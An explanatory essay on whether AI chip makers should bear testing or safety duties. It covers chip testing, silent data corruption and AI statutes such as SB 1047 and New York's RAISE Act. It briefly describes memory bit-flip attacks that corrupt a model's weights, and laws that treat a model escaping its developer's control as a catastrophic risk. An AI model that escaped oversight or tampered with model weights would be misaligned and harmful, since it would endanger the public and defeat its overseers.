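# Should chip makers have to test AI training hardware for safety?

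## What does a chip maker supply, and how can it contribute to harm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) chips are processors built for the calculations involved in training and running AI models. A few companies, of which Nvidia is the largest, design the chips and sell them mostly to cloud companies, which install them by the thousand in data centres and rent out their use. The chip maker does not choose what the chips compute. One customer might train a model that forecasts rain, while another runs a chatbot that a user may ask how to break into a water company's control system.

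The policy question is whether the law should require chip makers (the companies that design and sell AI chips) to test their products, certify them or take other care over them, because someone may use the chips to build or run an AI system that causes very large harm. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) observes that regulators in most other sectors restrict the sale of products that fail to meet specifications, or hold manufacturers liable for the harm their products cause. AI chips fit that precedent badly in one respect, because a chip can meet every specification and still be used to build or run a system that causes a disaster.

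### Why regulators look at chips at all

Much of the interest in governing AI through hardware comes from how few companies make the chips. Chips are also physical objects, so officials can count them and their holders can keep other people from using them. Two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time, whereas a trained AI model is a file that anyone can easily copy once its developer has published it. Sastry and colleagues base their case for hardware governance on these properties of chips and the small number of suppliers.

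The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google and Amazon making up much of the remainder. The figure has to be estimated because chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell, and a company's share of computing power can differ considerably from its share of revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind such figures, covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that together supply the large majority of the total. Sastry and colleagues gave Nvidia a share of over 90% in 2024, but they counted only graphics processing units for data centres, the type of chip Nvidia makes. Epoch also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the difference between the two figures does not show how much market share Nvidia has lost.

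Nvidia owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that fabricates chips for others. The largest foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, took 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to the market research firm TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) calls TSMC's share a record. Because the figure covers all kinds of chips, including those in phones, it understates TSMC's position in AI. TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip in American data centres, according to AI-Radar's *The Global AI Landscape*. TSMC in turn relies on a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML, for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

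The memory market is a little less concentrated. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together took about 87% of revenue from DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* from UDN. That revenue again includes memory for ordinary computers and phones.

A rule that bound three or four companies would therefore cover most of the AI computing power sold. Many other firms also contribute to AI. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* lists gas turbine manufacturers and telecom equipment providers among the layers of the industry, alongside chip designers and model developers. A turbine that powers a data centre helps to train models, but turbines also supply electricity for many other uses. Data-centre AI chips are used for little besides AI, so a rule on chips could target AI far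 more precisely.

Given these market shares, a rule on chip makers would cost little to enforce. But whether a chip maker knows anything useful about the harm, or could do anything to prevent it, depends on what happens to a chip between its design and its delivery to the user.

### What each party knows and controls

Nvidia's engineers design each chip's circuits and write the low-level software that other programs use to run it, so they know better than anyone who handles it later how it should behave. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon and controls the quality of fabrication. It knows the design and that Nvidia is the customer. A memory maker supplies stacks of fast memory, which sit in the same package as the processor. A server builder mounts several of these packages in a machine with power, cooling and network connections, and knows which company ordered the machine. All of these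 companies can do their jobs properly without knowing what the chip will compute.

Control of the machine passes to the compute provider, a company that owns AI chips and rents out their use, when the machine arrives. Sastry and colleagues explain that whoever holds a chip can generally prevent others from using it, if only by unplugging it from the network or the power supply. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Several of the best-known AI developers own very little computing power. OpenAI's comes primarily from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

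A compute provider knows who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but it is harder for the provider to tell what the customer's programs do. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both workload classification (telling one type of computation from another) and workload verification as unsolved technical problems.

The developer, the organisation that trains the model, knows far more about the model's purpose. It picks the data, tests what the model can do and decides who gets access. It controls access only while the model stays on its own or rented machines. If it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model) or a thief copies them, other people can run the model wherever they like. The last party is the user, who knows exactly what he or she wants from the model but may know nothing about the hardware.

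So Nvidia knows the most about the chip, companies further down the supply chain know less about the chip but more about its purpose, and the user knows the purpose best. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, warned regulators that some companies in an AI supply chain lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk that arises. He was referring to small firms that sell services directly to customers, but the point also applies to a chip designer several contracts away from the user. But Brown also argued that firms further down the chain need information from their suppliers to meet their own legal duties, and a way to report a problem to whichever supplier is best placed to fix it. For a fault in a chip's circuits, that supplier is the chip maker.

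Some chip makers can see how their chips are used. Google designs its own AI chips, owns most of them and trains its own models on them. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that its own designs supply almost 4 million of those. (Epoch converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's, so the figures may not reflect real performance.) Google can't easily claim that it only supplied a component when the model is also its own. A duty on "chip makers" would cover both Google, which can follow the whole process from chip to model, and companies that know little beyond what their customers order.

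A seller that ships tens of thousands of its best chips to one site can also be fairly sure that somebody there intends to train or run large AI models. But the buyer named on an order may not be the final recipient. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Export rules already require sellers to look out for diversion, the passing of goods to a forbidden buyer or country.

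### Why one chip serves a weather model, a chatbot and an attacker

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To run the model, a chip multiplies the input numbers by the weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers to produce an output. The output is the next fragment of a word in a chatbot, and may be the air pressure over Lisbon six hours from now in a weather model.

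Training is the search for good weights. The developer's software runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error in its output, calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and adjusts the weights to match. It then repeats the process with the next batch. The whole computation is called a training run, and engineers measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

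For language models there is a handy approximation. If a model has *N* weights and the developer trains it on *D* tokens (word fragments), then

training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

running FLOP ≈ 2 × *N* for each token the model reads or writes

For each token, a model does about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as much computation per token because the software must also compute corrections to the weights. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 17 days. Once the model is trained, the arithmetic for one token would take one of these chips about half a millisecond, although in practice an operator would spread the weights over a few chips so that they fit in memory.

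The difference in scale affects what regulators can detect. Outsiders can find a large training run because it needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. A single copy of a finished model needs very little, so Sastry and colleagues think it extremely difficult to detect which computers are running one. They also caution that a small, specialised model can be dangerous without a large training run. Most AI chips are used for something other than the most advanced developers' work, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A duty attached to every chip would therefore apply mostly to chips used for ordinary business.

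Chips do the same multiplication and addition whatever the results are used for. Graphics processors were first built to draw images, and researchers began training neural networks on them in earnest around 2010 to 2012 because the arithmetic was suitable. An engineer with good access to a data centre might still tell a weather model from a chatbot, since the two differ in size and in how their chips exchange data. Telling an attacker from a legitimate user is much harder, and no property of the chip helps. A security engineer who asks a chatbot to explain a software flaw in order to repair it uses the same model and the same chips as a criminal who asks in order to exploit it.

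### Failure and misuse

A chip maker can contribute to a disaster in two very different ways. In the first, the chip fails. For example, it might get a multiplication wrong without signalling an error, and the mistake could spread into a system that people depend on, such as hospital software that reads scans for tumours. Small components can do disproportionate damage. Brown describes research on TensorFlow, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, which depended on 97 separate Python modules. A known flaw in one of them, a library for numerical work, was enough to crash programs built on the toolkit.

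In the second story, every chip works correctly, but a group uses a model to design a pathogen, or a careless developer releases a system that damages a power grid. Misuse here means harmful use of a product that works as designed, whether malicious or careless. A security flaw in the chip itself counts as failure, even if a criminal exploits it, because the flaw allows something the chip's designers meant to prevent.

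The law has long dealt with both stories for more familiar products, such as cars. A driver owes pedestrians and other road users a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to hurt them. Reasonable care is what a sensible person would do in the circumstances, such as watching the road and keeping the brakes in order. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading messages has failed to take reasonable care, which the law calls negligence.

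Under strict liability, by contrast, a driver injured because a bad weld made the brakes fail can recover money from the car's manufacturer even if the factory inspected its welds carefully. The driver does have to show a defect, which is a fault in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. If a bank robber escapes in a car that has no defect, the manufacturer would not ordinarily owe the bank anything.

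Critical harm is a newer term from recent AI statutes and bills. It means very large harm, which legislators define by deaths, injuries or money lost, with thresholds that vary from one bill to the next. Helping someone poison a city's water supply is the kind of harm from a model that would plausibly qualify.

Under these terms, the question about chip makers has two parts. The first is how much testing the law can reasonably require before sale, and who should pay when a chip fails because of a fault that testing missed. The second applies when a chip works but the system around it does critical harm. It concerns what the company that sold the chip could have noticed about the buyer or the use, and what it could still have done about it at that point.

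## What can testing a chip before shipment show?

Chip makers already test every processor several times before they sell it, so a law requiring testing would add to an existing routine. The main stages are wafer probing, final test, burn-in and system-level test, and each one checks for manufacturing defects. AI chips go through much the same stages as older processors, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Semiconductors Require An Integrated Test Solution*.

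### From the wafer to the box

A foundry makes many copies of a chip on one disc of silicon, called a wafer. In wafer probing, a machine lowers fine needles onto each copy, sends in patterns of ones and zeros, and compares the output with the correct answer. It also measures electrical properties and signal delays. Only copies that pass go on to packaging, as *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) describes.

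Engineers choose the patterns by imagining simple faults. Take a circuit that should output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, and suppose its output is stuck at 0. Three of the four possible inputs still give the right answer, so only the pattern with two 1s exposes the fault. Software works out such patterns for a long list of imagined faults, and the maker can then calculate a score:

fault coverage = imagined faults that the patterns detect ÷ all imagined faults

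A regulator might naturally ask for this number, which shows how thoroughly the maker tested against its own list of faults but not whether the chip is sound. Real defects often behave differently from the faults on that list. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, cites an estimate that, for one class of defects, over 90% of detections happened by chance, when a pattern aimed at one fault exposed another.

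Final test repeats the electrical checks after the chip is packaged. The thousands or even millions of connections inside an AI chip's package can fail too, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerator Testing Depends On DFT Innovations*. Burn-in then runs the chip, usually for some hours, at a higher temperature and voltage than a customer would, so that weak parts fail in the factory instead of in a data centre.

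In system-level test, the maker puts the chip on a board that imitates a real computer and runs real software on it. *Exploring the Mysteries of System-Level Test* (Polian, Anders and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of starting an operating system and several demanding programs to see whether anything crashes. This can catch faults that the earlier stages miss. In some reported cases, a bad connection failed only when the temperature difference between two parts of the chip passed a certain point. However, system-level test has no equivalent of fault coverage. The maker can report which software it ran, but nobody has a good way to calculate what share of faults that software would find.

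Sources disagree about how long a maker can practically test each chip. Mitra and colleagues write that manufacturers often regard more than several minutes per chip as impractical. In Electronic Design's *System-Level Test for Next-Generation AI and HPC Devices*, Davette Berry, a vice-president at Advantest, reports sequences of 30 minutes to over two hours for some AI chips and other complex devices. Advantest sells test equipment and so has an interest in longer tests, but these times are plausible for chips this expensive. Testing a million chips a year for 45 minutes each would occupy about 86 test stations around the clock, and Berry puts the practical number at over 100.

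Makers are also under pressure to test less. An exploratory study at the chip company NXP proposed dropping 42% to 74% of the individual tests for some devices. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cautions that this reduction does not translate directly into time saved, and that a cheaper test programme is no improvement if it lets defects reach customers. A law that only required chip makers "to test" would leave all of these choices to them.

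### Wrong answers without a warning

Some broken processors keep running and return wrong results with no error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Programmers generally assume that a broken processor will crash or stop instead.

Facebook (now Meta) traced files missing from a database to a single faulty processor core. The software calculated each file's size before decompressing it. The core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, so the software treated a full file as empty and skipped it. The same core gave the correct answer, 142, for 1.1⁵². *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reported hundreds of processors with silent faults among hundreds of thousands of machines. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google's engineers found a few bad cores per several thousand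 machines.

Those were ordinary processors, but Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model (2024) gave fault counts for AI chips. The training run had 419 unplanned interruptions over 54 days on about 16,000 Nvidia H100s. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty graphics processors, 72 to the memory stacked beside those processors, and only six to silent data corruption. Six is a minimum, because the count includes only corruption that somebody noticed.

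Factory tests seem to miss many defects, according to newer figures. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that the factory missed, whatever the type of chip. The industry expects 100 to 500 per million. About 1,000 per million can corrupt data silently. Meta (2025) reports a similar rate, about one silent fault per thousand devices.

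Dimitris Gizopoulos, who teaches computer architecture at the University of Athens, objects in Computer Architecture Today that "one in a thousand" refers to defective chips, not errors. A chip with a damaged circuit does no harm while its programs don't use that circuit. He thinks the problem is real but that some speakers exaggerate it. For AI chips already known to be defective, Mitra and colleagues report a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or roughly one every six and a half weeks. At that rate, a two-hour factory test could easily miss the defect.

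The wrong answers also tend to look normal. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia and university researchers, simulated permanent faults in part of a data-centre graphics processor. Only 1% of the corrupted values were special values such as infinity or "not a number", which software often watches for as signs of trouble. About half were zeros, and the rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. The simulation used stuck wires, the same simplified kind of fault that test engineers assume, so the exact shares may differ in real chips.

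The best evidence from real AI chips comes from *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 graphics processors that had corrupted data in clusters at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Standard stress tests, such as long loops of matrix multiplication, missed more than 60% of defective devices. Tests can miss a defect that appears only in some number formats. Four of the chips made errors when multiplying matrices in at least one 32-bit or 64-bit format, but calculated correctly in both 16-bit formats that the researchers tried. A factory test that used only those 16-bit formats would have passed all four.

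A factory cannot test a chip on every possible input, because there are too many for any computer to work through. Suppose a circuit multiplies two lists of 16 numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. If each number has 16 bits, the inputs total 512 bits, so there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible inputs. Temperature, voltage and the chip's previous calculations also affect whether a fault appears, so a test might miss a fault even if it used the numbers that can trigger it.

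Some faults do not exist yet when the chip ships. In ByteDance's records, checks before deployment caught 25% of the silent faults. Another 25% appeared in the first two months, 10% more within six months and 40% around a year after installation. These percentages come from one company and a small number of chips, but Google's experience was similar. For one type of server, a few days of testing after installation caught only 12% of the machines that proved defective. Zheng and colleagues blame gradual damage from heavy use, while Mitra and colleagues blame weaknesses left by manufacturing, some of which get worse early in a chip's life. If either explanation is right, a longer factory test would find more bad chips but still miss many. Checks after sale are better suited to faults that develop later.

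A maker could build in stronger protection by having the hardware do every calculation twice and compare the answers. Tung and colleagues put the overhead at a factor of two, or three if the system must also correct the error. That may be reasonable for a computer that flies an aircraft, but for a chatbot it would roughly double the hardware bill to prevent errors that mostly crash programs, lose data or waste computing time. Errors in a finished model can be worse. Meta warns that they can bypass rules on privacy or integrity. It is hard to say how often these errors matter, and Nvidia's summary of a talk at the @Scale conference describes their effect on large-scale training and use of language models as poorly understood.

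### What a security test covers

The faults described so far are accidental. A security tester looks for faults that somebody could cause or exploit on purpose, and two obvious places to look are the firmware and the memory.

Firmware is the built-in software that starts the chip and controls functions such as power and clock speed. A well-designed chip checks a digital signature before it loads new firmware, so that only the maker's code can run. A laboratory can try to load altered code, reinstall an old version with known flaws, or get in through a connection meant for the maker's engineers. If these attempts fail, the maker can certify that the firmware version tested resisted them. The result is much weaker evidence about the next version, and no evidence about attacks that nobody at the laboratory thought of.

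A memory cell stores a bit as a small electrical charge. Repeatedly reading one row of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. In 2025, security researchers flipped bits this way in a graphics processor's memory and showed that doing so could ruin the accuracy of an AI model stored there.

A single bit can do so much damage because of how computers store numbers. In the common 16-bit format, five bits give the number's scale. Flipping the highest of them turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. The model multiplies its inputs by that weight, and the result is so large that the rest of the calculation has little effect. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair a single flip, but on some products the owner can switch it off.

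A maker can test whether a chip's memory withstands known patterns of repeated reading, and can certify the result for the temperatures and settings it tested. But memory changes with age. In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerators Usher In New Era For IC Test*, a Synopsys manager describes data-centre operators repeating such tests during scheduled downtime to find weaknesses before they cause a failure.

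Security testing is worthwhile, and it bears on critical harm more directly than testing for wiring defects does, because an attacker who can alter a model in a hospital or a power company might do serious damage. But a secure chip protects the model on it from outsiders, and it does so equally well when the chip's owner is the attacker.

### Why no chip test reveals future use

Consider a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size that some AI laws use as a threshold. A modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. In a large run it might average 40% of that, since it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so:

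operations per chip = 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹

chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000

One chip on its own would need about 7,900 years.

If Google's estimates apply, around 32 of these chips could at some point corrupt data silently. At the median rate above, those 32 would together produce about 60 wrong outputs over the 90 days. Better factory testing could reduce both numbers, which would benefit whoever is paying for the training run, even if that person is a criminal.

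Each of the 32,000 chips mostly multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) describes these multiplications as dominating training. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 × 10¹² arithmetic operations, or just under three thousandths of a second at the speed assumed here. A chip that did nothing else could repeat this nearly three billion times in 90 days. None of these multiplications shows what the finished model will be for, and the developer may choose the data and the training method long after the chip has left the factory.

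If one of two identical chips will go to a weather service and the other to a group that wants to attack water companies, any test before shipment must give the same result for both. A longer or more expensive test wouldn't help, because there is no difference between the chips to measure.

The maker could load a dangerous model onto the chip as part of the test. But by the ordinary standards of chip testing, the chip would pass if it ran the model correctly, even if the model produced instructions for making a weapon.

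Testing shows a chip's capabilities, such as its speed and how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. Export rules rely on such performance figures, which can distinguish a data-centre chip from a laptop chip but can't distinguish between data-centre customers.

A trained model, unlike a chip, gives a tester behaviour to observe. An evaluator can ask it to break into a simulated company network and count how often it succeeds, or have biologists grade its answers to questions about growing a pathogen. A badly worded task may miss an ability that the model has, and somebody may retrain the model afterwards. Still, these tests can reveal differences in dangerous abilities between two models, which testing the two identical chips cannot do. A law meant to find out whether an AI system is dangerous has to require tests of the model, and the developer is much better placed to run them than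 the chip maker.

### What a chip maker could truthfully certify

Certification only helps if the person signing could know that the statement is true. For a chip about to leave the factory, the possible statements vary a great deal:

| Statement | Could the maker truthfully sign it at shipment? |
|---|---|
| This chip passed the listed tests at the stated temperatures, voltages and durations. | Yes |
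| This chip reached the stated speed. | Yes |
| This firmware version resisted the listed attacks. | Yes, for that version and those attacks |
| No more than a stated number of chips per million have silent faults. | Only as an estimate, with evidence from chips in use |
| This chip will never return a wrong result. | No |
| Nobody will use this chip to build or run a harmful AI system. | No |

No test can establish the last statement, though the maker may know something relevant from its sales records. A maker that has reason to believe its buyer is a front for a criminal group knows more about likely misuse than it could learn from testing the chip. If a law required a certificate of "safety" without specifying which of these statements it meant, makers would be tempted to certify one of the first three and let the public assume the last.

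The statement about faults per million is the most useful one that makers don't routinely have to prove. It could help a data-centre operator decide how much checking its own software needs, or a hospital supplier decide whether to run important calculations twice. But the maker learns the true number mainly from its customers, who don't pass on much information. Google sends fewer than 10% of the defective chips it detects back for detailed analysis, according to Mitra and colleagues, and the manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of the chips it returned.

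An outside laboratory could check the claim by sampling. To be 95% confident that fewer than 100 chips per million were faulty, it would have to test about 30,000 chips and find no faulty ones. At two hours per chip, this would occupy 100 test stations for 25 days. The laboratory would also need a considerably better test than the factory's, because all 30,000 chips would already have passed that one. Nvidia sells enough chips to make this practical for a popular model, but a start-up that had built only 5,000 chips could not supply the sample.

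## Whom do "reasonable care" and "critical harm" bind in AI laws?

No chip maker can certify that nobody will misuse its chips, but a legislature could instead require reasonable care to avoid critical harm. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar requirement, SB 1047, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, so it never bound anyone. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of the law that California adopted a year later. The bill is still worth reading closely because it has far more detail than its successors about what care would involve.

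### What SB 1047 required of developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. It defined a developer as anyone who trained such a model, or who fine-tuned one (trained it further on extra data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million.

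A developer had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model "that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Before training, it had to protect the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, it had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

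The legislators defined critical harm as any of these, where a covered model caused or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
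- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill did not define "mass casualties". The $500 million figure did not apply to weapons, so a nerve agent that closed a port for a month without killing anyone would have counted only under the last item.

Harm did not count as critical harm if it resulted from a model giving out information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as a textbook account of how chlorine gas injures the lungs. Harm from a model combined with other software did not count either if the model did not materially contribute to what that software could do. The harm also had to come from the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model.

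The words "materially enabling" had no definition either. "Causing" covers a model that breaks into a power company's network by itself, and "materially enabling" adds a model that helps a person do it. Without those added words, a developer could always answer that the attacker caused the harm. The exclusion for public information suggests that the help had to be something the attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere.

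### What SB 1047 required of cluster operators

SB 1047 also had rules about hardware. In the final text, these duties fell on "a person that operates a computing cluster", not on chip makers such as Nvidia. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early version, described the bill as covering developers and "those providing the computing power to train such models".

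The California Legislature defined a computing cluster as a set of machines, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, that could be used to train AI and had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so:

chips needed = 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000

The definition did not specify a number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so an operator who counted 8-bit operations would have reached the threshold with around 50,000 chips.

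The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator then had to:

- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keep the internet addresses and times of each access
- keep its own compliance records for seven years
- be able to shut down promptly whatever the customer was using to train or run models

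If the customer kept coming back for that much computing power, the operator had to check its information again each time.

These requirements did not create a duty of reasonable care to avoid critical harm. The operator had to find out whether a customer planned to train a very large model, but it did not have to find out whether the model would be dangerous, or refuse the business if the model was. An operator that accurately recorded a terrorist group's name and bank details and kept the off switch working would have met these requirements, though other laws would have applied. The fines were also small for companies of this size. An operator could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation, whereas a developer whose violation caused injury or an imminent threat to public safety could owe up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a covered model, that maximum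 was at least $10 million.

The size threshold would also have let a compute provider rent out a cluster large enough to train a covered model without identifying the customer. About 32,000 modern AI chips can complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, but their combined peak speed is a third of the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, or two-thirds if the operator counts 8-bit operations. The developer would still have had its own duties.

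Chip sellers had no duties under either set of rules. If Nvidia had sold 100,000 chips to a cloud company, the cloud company, as the cluster's operator, would have had to identify its customers. Nvidia would have come under the bill only if it ran such a cluster for customers itself or trained a covered model. Google would probably have come under it as both operator and developer, but designing chips would have made no difference. It made sense to put the duty on operators, given what they know and control.

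### The laws that followed

California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois then closely followed both states' definitions and thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It added a yearly audit by an independent outsider, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The audit requirement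 starts only in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

| Law | Parties bound | Harm threshold | Standard of conduct | Duty on chip sellers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Developers of covered models; operators of very large clusters | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage for some harms | Developers: reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk. Operators: customer checks and shutdown capability | No |
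| SB 53, California (in force) | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage | Publish a safety framework and reports; report serious incidents | No |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York (from January 2027) | The same | The same | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours; do not mislead | No |
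| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | The same | Closely follows California and New York | Similar duties, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | No |

The newer laws use "catastrophic risk" instead of "critical harm". A California State Assembly committee's analysis explains that under SB 53, the risk must be foreseeable and significant, and the developer must "materially contribute" to the harm by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model. The definition covers only what a frontier developer does with a model, so selling the hardware falls outside it, even though a chip maker might well contribute materially to a disaster in the ordinary sense of those words.

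The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the harm would arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

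New York's definition is narrower than SB 1047's in some ways. If a criminal got precise instructions from a chatbot, followed them himself and did $700 million of damage to a water company, SB 1047 would have treated that as a critical harm. New York's law would not, because the damage is below $1 billion. Even at $2 billion it probably wouldn't count, because a human directed the attack. But New York's figure of 50 people includes the seriously injured, and it gives a court a more definite standard than "mass casualties".

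The New York State Senate text has no equivalent of SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care, and the phrase "due care" appears only in the legislators' statement of intent. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, so a developer might satisfy the law by committing to little in its framework and meeting those commitments. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

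Hardware suppliers have no duties under this text, and the duties in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the Illinois bill, also concern developers. A chip maker would become a frontier developer only by training a sufficiently large model of its own. But New York left developers free to argue that someone else was responsible for a disaster, and that could be the maker of a chip that failed.

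### Nvidia's signature on the White House accord

Nvidia accepted some commitments on September 29, 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI also signed. The one-page accord is not legally enforceable, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the meeting but did not sign.

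In the document quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the companies promise to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment", including any risk that the models hack into other systems. Each company also promises to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assess it independently, and a committee of its board oversee the whole arrangement.

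None of the four layers, as the press quoted and summarised them, includes testing chips, vetting their buyers or tracking them after sale. The closest is a general statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". One could stretch this to cover Nvidia's chips, which make up most of its technology, but the specific commitments that follow concern models. For Nvidia, they apply to the models it trains and deploys, which are a small part of its business.

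The accord could still have some legal effect. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that courts might come to treat the accord as an industry standard, and that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break their public promises. Either would concern how Nvidia handles models, since that is what it promised to control.

### SB 1047 with "chip" in place of "model"

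Legislators who wanted to include chip makers could try adapting the central duty of SB 1047:

> A chip maker shall take reasonable care to avoid producing a chip that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

It reads well enough, but almost every phrase causes trouble.

If the duty applies to "a chip", it is hard to argue that any single chip poses an unreasonable risk, because when about 32,000 chips share a training run, each does around 0.003% of the work. If the duty applied to the whole product line instead, some of the chips would probably reach criminals, but far more would be put to ordinary uses such as forecasting rain and answering emails. The maker could then either withdraw the product from everyone or carry on as before. To distinguish between sales, the maker would have to assess each order, including who is buying, how many chips they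 want and what they intend to do with them. But then "producing" is the wrong verb, because the maker may have produced the chips before it knew who would buy them.

SB 1047 also required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The answer may vary between models, but it is always yes for data-centre chips, so the same assessment would reveal nothing about a particular chip.

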